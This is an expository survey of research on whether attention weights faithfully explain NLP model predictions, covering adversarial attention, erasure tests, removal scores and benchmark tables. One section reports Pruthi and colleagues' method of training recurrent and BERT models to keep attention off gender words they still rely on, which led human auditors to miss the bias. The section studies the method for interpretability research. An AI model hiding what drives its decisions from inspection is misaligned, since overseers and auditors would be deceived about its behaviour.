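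The diabetes model's attention weights are much harder to replace without changing its predictions. When the divergence reaches 0.646, F1 drops to 0.690, below the 0.706 of the model with equal weights. The outputs change by only 0.051 on average, but about four in five test summaries are negative, so the average can hide large changes in the positive ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in output against the change in attention. If attention determines the output, the curve should rise steeply from the start. Most of their curves stayed low at first and rose later, though the curve for positive diabetes cases came close to the steep shape. They accept that the low curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. However, the results of Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search lie well below the curves, so that search exaggerates how easy it is.

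With λ = 0, the new model is trained only to copy the original's outputs, yet its attention ended up close to the original's, with divergences of 0.043 to 0.098. Ordinary training apparently tends to produce similar weights, even though very different ones could also reproduce the outputs.

### Lending the weights to a simpler network

The remaining test is whether the attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a network that processes each word independently of its neighbours, then averages the results using weights fixed in advance. They compared equal weights, weights learned by the word-level network itself, the original recurrent model's weights, and those of the adversarial model with λ = 0.001. The table gives F1 scores.

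| Dataset | Equal | Learned by the word-level network | From the original model | From the adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performs better with the original weights than with weights it learns itself. On IMDB, its F1 is 0.905 with the original weights, about as high as the recurrent model's, but 0.700 with the adversarial weights, well below its score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures real information about how words relate to labels.

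The comparison between the original and adversarial weights is lopsided. KL(α_a‖α_b) is largest when the new model puts all its attention on the word that the original weighted least. If the original gives more weight to informative words, the loss pushes the adversary towards uninformative ones, so its weights will almost certainly be poor guides. Other alternative weights might do better. On the anaemia data, the adversarial weights work as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few strongly indicative words to which even the adversary still gave some weight.

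A more basic limitation is that the test measures how useful the weights are to another network. An informative word helps the word-level network whether or not the recurrent model relied on it. The adversarial weights might also describe the adversary accurately, because its encoder can move information from "dreadful" to a neighbouring position, where the attention can pick it up. The word-level network has no such encoder, so the same weights would be useless to it.

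### What each side can conclude

Jain and Wallace can conclude that, for many texts, a recurrent classifier's output does not depend on where its attention falls. A heatmap alone therefore can't establish that the classifier made its prediction because of the highlighted words. They can't conclude that ordinary attention weights rank words wrongly, since other weights can give the same prediction even when the ranking is correct. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models don't prove this either, because two models may reach the same predictions in different ways, and each heatmap may describe its own model well.

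Wiegreffe and Pinter's results support the conclusion that trained weights are not arbitrary and that how freely they can vary depends on the dataset. The results don't establish that attention is faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim that they do. They confirm that adversarial models exist for some tasks, and write that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention weights for a single faithful account of a prediction. A summary of their paper in AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) warns against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to run the tests on their own tasks.

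By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under some conditions. They were less optimistic about using it to explain individual predictions by large language models. A model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer has about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no longer one obvious heatmap to use as the explanation.

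### An attempt to restore uniqueness

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to defend attention as an explanation by removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They project the weights onto the directions perpendicular to every change that sums to zero and leaves the weighted sum of hidden states unchanged, and call the result efficient attention. Any two sets of weights with the same weighted sum then have the same projection. They report that the original weights and those from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models have nearly the same projection, so most of the apparent difference between them has no effect on the weighted sum.

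The mathematics does not support this conclusion. Two sets of weights share a projection if they average the same hidden states to the same vector, but the adversarial model has its own encoder, so its hidden states differ. The method also removes nothing unless some hidden states are linear combinations of others. An average SST sentence has 19 words and each hidden state has at least 128 numbers, so the projection will normally return the original weights. Different weights can give the same prediction here because the output layer reduces the weighted sum to a single logit, a step that efficient attention leaves out.

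The reported match is also loose. By one measure in the appendix, the distance between the two projections is 0.15 on AG News and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups, while the corresponding distances between predictions are 0.009 and 0.167. The projection can also produce negative numbers, which aren't valid attention weights, although Naim and Asher offer a proof that it can't. For example, if three positions have one-dimensional hidden states of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projected weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

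### Training a model to hide the words it uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary has to attend to different words, whatever they are. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, set a more practical goal. They choose words that a model ought not to use, such as "she" or "Mr.", and train the model to keep its attention off them. If s is the share of attention on the designated words, they add the penalty

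−λ ln(1 − s)

to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is zero when the words get no attention, about 0.69λ when they get half, and grows without limit as s approaches 1. For models with several attention heads, the researchers penalise either the average over the heads or the head that attends to the words most, in case an auditor inspects the heads one by one.

They chose four classification tasks in which the designated words help a lot. The first is to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most surgeons in the data are men, and the researchers strengthened this link by discarding nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons. The second is to identify gender in Wikipedia biographies, with labels based entirely on pronouns. The third pairs each SST sentence with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the model has to judge the SST sentence's sentiment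 while hiding its attention to that entire sentence. The fourth is to predict from reference letters whether a graduate school admitted the applicant, with the student's rank and percentile as the designated words.

The table compares models without access to the designated words, ordinary models, and models trained with λ = 1. Accuracy and attention are percentages. For BERT, the attention value is from the head that attends most to the designated words.

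| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Recurrent | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | below 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | below 0.001 |
| Gender | Recurrent | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | below 0.0001 |
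| Sentiment | Recurrent | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | below 0.001 |
| Letters | Recurrent | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | below 0.01 |
| Letters | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 | below 0.01 |

BERT classifies the sentiment of a sentence with 90% accuracy while placing almost no attention on it. Since accuracy is near chance without the sentence, the model must still be using it. The deception fails for the recurrent model on two tasks. On sentiment, the model loses most of its advantage, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect it has too few parameters to combine high accuracy with low attention. On the reference letters, its accuracy falls to 74.2%, slightly below that of the model without the words, so the penalty may have stopped it from using them.

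The ordinary models in this experiment are fairly good evidence for attention as an explanation. Gender words make up 6.5% of the occupation data, yet the recurrent model places half of its attention on them, and it places 96.8% on the pronouns when they determine the label. Someone checking these heatmaps would have found the model's reliance on gender words. The results show that a developer can deliberately make attention hide what a model uses, which matters most when the developer is under investigation.

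The same method works beyond classification. In artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, the researchers know which input item each output item comes from. They cut the attention on that item from 94.1% to 0.01% and kept accuracy at 99.8%. In English-to-German translation, a mild penalty reduced the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the BLEU score from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the attention to 1.1% and the score to 20.6.

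#### How the models keep using the words

Recurrent models can pass information between words before attention is applied. After training the recurrent gender classifier, Pruthi and colleagues set its remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, evidently because the neighbouring hidden states contained the gender.

A model that applies attention directly to word vectors has no such route, and zeroing the pronouns cut its accuracy to about 50%. Training had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer. Each position adds its attention weight times its contribution, α_tv_t, to the logit. A weight of 0.01 on a contribution of −150 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on a contribution of −3, but a heatmap shows only the weights.

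Training can thus change where a model attends without changing what it relies on. The opposite method, which uses a loss to pull attention towards important words, could therefore fail too, because a model could satisfy that loss while still basing its decision on something else.

#### The human study

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heatmaps for the occupation classifier and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students saw 50 examples from each of three recurrent models, which were all about 96% accurate. They suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions, but none of the predictions by the model trained to hide that influence or the model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method.

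The students then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary heatmaps scored 3.00 and the deceptive ones 2.67, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored only 1.00, because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. The deceptive model was more convincing than the adversary because it kept attending to relevant words such as "medicine".

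The study had only three participants, although they agreed almost perfectly, and it had no way to check whether gender decided an individual prediction. Removing the gender words lowers the recurrent model's accuracy by only about three percentage points, so gender may have decided fewer than 66% of the cases. But the drop means that gender must have decided some, and the deceptive attention heatmaps led the students to suspect none.

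### Question answering and inference

Most of these adversaries classify single texts, where attention may be easier to manipulate. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) describes a manual check of 100 examples with original weights and 100 with shuffled weights for each kind of task. After shuffling, most predictions stayed correct on single texts but not on tasks with a pair of texts. One likely reason is that a film review contains many signs of the same opinion, while the answer to a question is often in one place.

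Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found a similar divide when they repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training. It produced different attention distributions, to varying degrees, on seven classification datasets, but not on bAbI or SNLI. The mean JS divergence reached 0.664 on AG News, with 96% accuracy, but only 0.194 on the drug tweets.

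This suggests, but does not prove, that attention is harder to replace when a model has to find a specific piece of information. Wen and colleagues mention the failure only briefly and give no figures. A different loss might have succeeded, since Pruthi and colleagues moved attention away from the right words in translation and sequence reversal. Jain and Wallace had also found weights far from the originals for individual bAbI and SNLI examples, although Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in question answering these weights tended to move to another occurrence of the same word. In one bAbI story, both John and Sandra travel to the garden, so a model can read the answer to "Where is Sandra?" from either occurrence of "garden".

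Wen and colleagues mainly studied how attention relates to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They grouped hidden states by attention rank, with the most attended state from every test text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. They estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output. For recurrent models with additive attention, groups with more attention generally had higher mutual information with the output, with an average weighted Kendall's τ of 0.92.

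In the adversarial models, τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. Wen and colleagues see this as a sign that attention is robust, but it is equally consistent with the deception that Pruthi and colleagues describe. If the encoder moves information to new positions and attention follows it, the most attended hidden states will still be the most informative even though the words at those positions are not, so attention can mislead readers about which words mattered.

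## Zeroing attention weights until the decision changes

Attention weights might still rank the hidden states correctly by importance, even where a heatmap misleads readers about the words. Serrano and Smith tested this weaker claim by attention erasure. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest, leaving the hidden states unchanged. They reasoned that erasing a larger weight should change the output more than erasing a smaller one.

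### Datasets and models

One of the four datasets has questions to classify by topic, and the other three have reviews to classify by rating. The IMDB reviews have ten possible ratings here, instead of the two classes in Jain and Wallace's version.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
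| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, using six designs on each of four datasets. Three of the designs are hierarchical, like the networks of Yang and colleagues, and end with attention over sentences. The other three are flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. Within each group, one design has a recurrent encoder, one has a convolutional encoder that mixes a position only with its two nearest neighbours on either side, and one has no encoder. They erased weights only in the final attention layer, so each erased weight belonged to a sentence in the hierarchical models and to a word in the flat ones.

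### Erasing one position

The first test compares the position with the most attention to another position chosen at random. If p is the original distribution over classes and q the distribution after an erasure, the comparison is

ΔJS = JS(p, q_top) − JS(p, q_random).

A positive value means that the top position mattered more. The value was positive for the vast majority of documents, and nearly all the negative values were close to zero. Most of the negative values came from documents in which the two positions had similar weights, so the top position rarely mattered less when its weight was clearly higher.

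Attention weights were less informative about how much erasing a position changed the output. Even when the top weight exceeded a randomly chosen one by 0.4, erasing either position often changed the output by almost the same amount. A clear difference appeared only when one weight was much larger than the rest.

The next table shows decision flips in the hierarchical recurrent models, as percentages of test documents.

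| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | about 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | about 2.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | about 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures flips the decision, it is usually the erasure of the top sentence, by a ratio of between three and nine to one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither erasure does. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal. For example, a question about sport may mention sport three times, and any one mention is enough to classify it.

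### A review with two redundant sentences

Redundancy can hide importance from this test, just as it hid "dreadful" and "awful" from leave-one-out scores. Take a two-class hierarchical model and a review of four sentences, with these attention weights and contributions to the logit of the positive class:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Contribution v_t | Probability of "positive" after erasing it |
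|---|---|---|---|
| I saw it on Tuesday. | 0.40 | 0 | 0.056 |
| The plot is dreadful. | 0.25 | −4 | 0.282 |
| The acting is awful. | 0.25 | −4 | 0.282 |
| The music is lovely. | 0.10 | 3 | 0.098 |

The logit is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0.3 = −1.7, which gives a probability of 0.154, so the model predicts "negative". No single erasure raises the probability above 0.5. Erasing both complaints leaves weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the other two sentences. This raises the logit to 0.6 and the probability to 0.646, so the decision flips.

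The example also shows how attention can fail as a ranking. Someone who erases sentences in order of attention starts with the one about Tuesday, which contributes nothing, and so has to erase three sentences to flip the decision when two would have been enough.

### Erasing positions in order

Serrano and Smith therefore erased positions cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ideally, that number would be compared with the size of the smallest set whose erasure changes the class, but even a review of 16 sentences has 65,535 non-empty subsets to check. They instead compared attention with three other rankings. If erasing by one of these repeatedly changes the class with fewer erasures, the attention ranking does not put the smallest set first.

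The first alternative is a random order. The second ranks positions by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, largest positive values first. The third multiplies that derivative by the attention weight. In the four-sentence review, the derivatives are proportional to −v_t, whose values are 0, 4, 4 and −3. Both the gradient and the product rank the two complaints first, and the decision flips once both are erased.

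The product makes sense because erasing a position removes its weight times its contribution. But it ignores the redistribution of the freed attention, which the formula for removing one word from "a dull film" took into account. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive a version that covers several positions at once. If α_j is the weight of position j, G_j is the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the average of these derivatives weighted by attention, then erasing a set R lowers the logit by approximately

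Σ_{j in R} α_j(G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_{j in R} α_j).

Subtracting Ḡ accounts for the redistribution, and the denominator accounts for the rescaling. In a classifier with a linear output layer, G_j is v_j and the formula is exact. For the two complaints it gives 0.5 × (−4 + 1.7) / 0.5 = −2.3, which matches the size of the rise from −1.7 to 0.6. Wahba and colleagues use the formula to select attention heads in models that describe images. Across six such models, blocking the selected heads' attention to the image affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. This is expected, since they designed the score to approximate that intervention.

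#### Attention against gradients

Erasing weights in order of attention usually flipped the decision sooner than erasing them in random order, but in models with encoders it often took many more erasures than either gradient-based ranking. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In ten of them, it needed fewer on more than half of all documents. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better still. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

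Erasing the position that the plain gradient ranked first flipped fewer decisions than erasing attention's first choice in 14 of the 24 models, whereas the product's first choice flipped more than attention's in all 24. The gradient probably did worse because a position can have a large derivative and almost no attention, in which case erasing it does nothing. The product also beat attention in a different test in *Reading Why* (2026), where removing the word it ranked first flipped 33 to 40% of decisions in three models, compared with 24 to 34% for attention.

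The comparison puts attention at a disadvantage because attention weights are never negative, so unlike the gradient, they can't distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. A model that attends heavily to "The music is lovely" may be using it as evidence against the predicted class, in which case erasing it early only delays the flip. Ranking by attention could therefore require more erasures than ranking by gradient and still identify the positions with the largest effects in either direction.

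The results are also relevant to an earlier doubt about Jain and Wallace's correlations, that the disagreement might lie among words that hardly matter. Serrano and Smith added up the original attention on the positions erased before each flip. For most models, the total was often lower by 0.25 or more when they erased positions by a gradient-based ranking instead of by attention. Some gap is inevitable, because erasing in attention order removes the most attention possible for any given number of erasures. But a gap of 0.25 suggests that the rankings also differ among the heavily weighted positions.

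#### How late the decision flips

With all four rankings, the decision often changed only after a large share of the attention weights had been zeroed. This was most striking in the flat recurrent models, which usually attend over hundreds of words. A softmax tends to give a few words large weights and the rest tiny ones, yet the decision often stayed the same after zeroing the weights of all the words that would stand out in a heatmap. In such cases, even a correct ranking would be a poor explanation, because nobody can take in hundreds of words as the reason for a decision.

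If erasing all but one position did not change the decision, Serrano and Smith replaced the attention layer's output with a vector of zeros. They excluded documents whose decision still did not change. A flip that occurs only at this last step reflects the class that the output layer assigns to an empty input, and does not show which positions the model relied on.

### Models without an encoder

In the encoderless models, where each hidden state is just the vector of its own word, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures than in the recurrent models. Attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although the product of the two still often needed the fewest erasures. Convolutional models fell between the encoderless and recurrent ones. The difference was much clearer in the flat models than in the hierarchical ones, probably because a document has so few sentences that a sentence's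 neighbours make up much of it.

Serrano and Smith attribute this to recurrent encoders spreading the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states. The early flips alone don't prove it, because random erasure also flipped the encoderless models' decisions sooner, so those decisions may just be more fragile. These models are also 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. The comparison between attention and gradients is stronger evidence, because both rankings are tested on the same model, so its fragility affects both, and attention matches gradients only in models without an encoder.

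### Limits of the test

Serrano and Smith studied only text classification, and they warn that decision flips would be too crude a measure for translation or language modelling, where almost any change might produce a different word. They tested additive attention in the final layer and did not examine scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads or self-attention. They also defined importance by the winning class, so finding what pushes the model towards any class, including one that loses, would require another measure.

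In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) raise the more radical objection that causal tests of attention must fail by design. They base it on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires "surgical" interventions that change one variable and hold the other causes fixed.

Erasure holds the hidden states fixed, but it can't change one weight alone, because the erased position's weight is redistributed among the remaining positions. The test therefore measures the combined effect of the removal and the redistribution, which is why erasing the sentence about Tuesday changes the probability, as removing "a" did in the three-word review.

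### Sentence pairs, questions and translation

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth and colleagues repeated the ΔJS test on single texts, pairs of texts and translation. On single texts, they found the same pattern, in which erasing either of two positions had similar effects even when their weights were very different. On pairs and translation, erasing the position with the highest weight changed the output substantially more than erasing a random one.

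They also replaced the attention weights with equal ones at test time. On four classification datasets, accuracy dropped by 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. On SNLI it dropped by 42.9 points, and on one translation dataset the BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 1.9. The SNLI drop is weak evidence about heatmaps, however, because that model's output layer receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence can influence the result only through the weights. Equal weights remove that influence completely. Even a model trained with equal weights reached just 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve.

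Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing attention to a gate, a component that scales each signal up or down. In a single-text classifier, a position's score depends only on its own hidden state and on learned parameters. They infer that the weights do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. This doesn't follow, because the encoderless classifiers score positions in the same way, yet their attention ranks them about as well as gradients do.

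In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) repeated the cumulative test with one-layer LSTM encoders. On several datasets, they too had to erase a large fraction of the hidden states in attention order before the decision changed. It changed quickly in question answering, because the models attended to the answer words and could not produce the answer without them. It changed late in paraphrase detection, where they argue that a model has to consider the whole sentence. A late change may therefore occur because the decision depends on many words, rather than because the ranking is bad.

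Translation allows a more detailed check because each output word has its own attention weights. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) erased the most attended source position for one output word at a time in a German-to-English model. Only 15% of content words stayed the same, compared with 52% of function words such as "the" and "is", which the model can often predict from the English it has already produced. The same researchers reported similar figures for German and Czech in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021).

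Serrano and Smith warned that when a model chooses from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a change in the output word is weak evidence of importance. Moradi and colleagues got more convincing evidence from the opposite intervention. When they put all the attention on the top position, 83% of content words stayed the same. The most attended hidden state is therefore close to sufficient as well as necessary for most content words, which is a much better result for attention than any of the document classifiers produced.

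### Erasure inside Transformers

Researchers now use a close relative of this test, attention knockout, on Transformers. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those positions zero weight and rescales the rest. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) credits the method to Geva and colleagues in 2023 and uses a variant that blocks attention to everything except the first token and the current one. Preserving attention to those two tokens, like rescaling, is meant to keep the model working under fairly normal conditions.

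Zeroing an attention weight removes less information in a Transformer than in a classifier with one attention layer, because earlier layers may have already copied the word's content to other positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports such a case in models that answer questions about images. Blocking the answer position's direct attention to the question reduced accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the tokens in between still carried the question's content. A small effect therefore shows only that the model did not need that one direct connection.

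Large effects are easier to interpret, and they do not always come from removing the inputs with the most attention. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines a model that also attends over the outputs of its earlier blocks. In the feed-forward parts of its layers, the current block's output received 60% of the attention, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original word embeddings received less than half as much attention, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38.

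Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried the reverse and increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation. A rise of 16 to 24% had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model. They conclude that these tokens contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. The evidence for this is thin, because the average weight in the LLaMA model rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the increase at a distance of five tokens but looked for its effects at 40 to 90.

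## Removing words from the input

Blocking an attention connection leaves the word in the text, where the rest of the network can still use it. Removing the word changes the text the encoder reads, so every hidden state and attention weight may change. In the recurrent gender classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its attention to pronouns, zeroing that attention made almost no difference, because neighbouring hidden states carried the gender information. Deleting the pronouns from the input would have removed that information before it reached those states.

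Removing words from the input tests whether attention weights rank the words correctly, whereas erasure tests how they rank the hidden states. A heatmap colours words, so most readers take it as a claim about words, which removal tests more directly. But removal is worse at showing why a test failed. If deleting a highly weighted word changes nothing, the attention layer may have ranked the hidden states badly, or it may have ranked them well after the encoder filled that position with information from other words.

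### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them for a text x, a set of extracted words r, and the probability p that the model gives to the class it predicts from the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

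sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation extracts the words the prediction depends on, so removing them should lower the model's confidence a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should lower it very little (low sufficiency). Either score is negative when the model becomes more confident instead.

The four-sentence review used earlier has attention weights of 0.40 on "I saw it on Tuesday", 0.25 on "The plot is dreadful", 0.25 on "The acting is awful" and 0.10 on "The music is lovely". The sentences' contributions to the positive class are 0, −4, −4 and 3. In this example, the model encodes each sentence separately, so deleting one only rescales the weights of the others. Given the full review, the model assigns "negative" a probability of 0.846. The table compares two ways of extracting two sentences.

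| Extracted sentences | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and plot (most attention) | 0.881 | −0.035 | 0.823 | 0.022 |
| Plot and acting (most negative contributions) | 0.354 | 0.491 | 0.982 | −0.136 |

The sentences with the most attention are nearly sufficient because one complaint is enough for a confident prediction. Their comprehensiveness is negative because the other complaint is still in the review. When a text repeats its evidence, sufficiency is a much easier test to pass than comprehensiveness.

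Attention gives every word a score, so one also has to decide how many words to extract. DeYoung and colleagues either extract as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or combine the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). Another common measure is the fraction of words one has to remove, highest-scored first, before the classifier's decision changes. Serrano and Smith applied the same measure at the attention layer.

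### Removal tests on language models

The newest results concern large language models. Inside a Transformer layer, each attention head averages a set of vectors called value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compared raw attention with three measures that also take these vectors into account. Two of them multiply the attention weight by the length of the value vector, with or without dividing by the length of the layer's output. The third also considers direction:

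c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j),

where v_j is the value vector of token j after the head's output projection and o_i is the layer's output at position i. This is the Transformer's counterpart of α_tv_t. A heavily attended token contributes nothing if its value vector is perpendicular to the output.

They ranked tokens by each measure in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The measure with direction did best for every model, dataset and removal rate. Raw attention did worst, even though they avoided one of its known weaknesses by not removing tokens that attract heavy attention but carry little content, such as the first one. The test only approximates input removal, because each head has its own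 ranking, so a token zeroed in one head can still affect the output through another. It also lacks a comparison with input gradients or a random order.

DeYoung and colleagues do include both. Their classifier passes BERT's output through a recurrent layer and averages the hidden states with additive attention. The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for film reviews, claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), questions about a passage (MultiRC), common-sense questions (CoS-E) and sentence inference (e-SNLI).

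| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

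On comprehensiveness, attention scored worse than the gradient on every dataset and, except on film reviews, little better than random order. On sufficiency, it scored better than the gradient on four of the five datasets, but worse than random on e-SNLI. LIME scored best throughout, but it has an advantage because it derives its scores from the model's outputs on texts with words missing, and the test also removes words. Attention's heatmaps were more plausible than the gradient's, matching the passages people had marked more closely on six of the benchmark's seven datasets, but they were less faithful by comprehensiveness.

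Attention does much better on the decision-flip test in ordinary fine-tuned Transformers. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tested such models as the baseline for a training method. They used BERT and two of its relatives, and took the last layer's attention from the special token that stands for the whole text, averaged over the heads. The table gives the average fraction of words removed before the decision flips, so lower is better. The Evidence Inference dataset is about the results of medical trials, and the SemEval dataset is about the sentiment of tweets.

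| Dataset | Random order | Attention | Attention × gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MultiRC | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| SemEval | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Attention beats random order and Integrated Gradients on all five datasets, by wide margins on AG News and Evidence Inference but only slightly on MultiRC. But the best ranking here is not necessarily a good explanation. On SST, one has to delete more than half of the sentence before the prediction changes.

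The same two researchers got a less favourable result in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), where they placed a separate attention layer on top of each of several encoders. The next table averages the paper's figures over five datasets and two attention formulas.

| Encoder | Attention | Attention × gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients |
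|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Attention ranks last with every encoder here, and it requires the most deletions to flip a decision when the encoder mixes the most information between words. Deleting only the most attended word flips 8.0% of decisions when the encoder handles each word separately and 4.8% with BERT. Most of the advantage of Integrated Gradients over attention disappears with BERT, where it requires almost as many deletions.

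Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ran a similar test on BERT, convolutional and recurrent classifiers. They masked from 0 to 100% of the words in steps of 10, in order of importance, and measured the area under the performance-loss curve. Gradient-based scores were the most faithful, ahead of LIME and a leave-one-out method that replaces each word with zeros. They did not test attention, so their results show only how well the alternatives to it perform.

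### Training a new classifier on the extracted words

Sufficiency tests run a model on fragments of text, which it was not trained to classify. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid this mismatch with a procedure called FRESH. They first fine-tune a BERT-type model on full texts and use it to score the words. They then extract either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. Finally, they train a second classifier on the extracts alone and test it on extracts from new texts.

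The table gives the second classifier's F1 with separately chosen words. The attention scores come from the second-to-last layer.

| Dataset | Share of words kept | Full text | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

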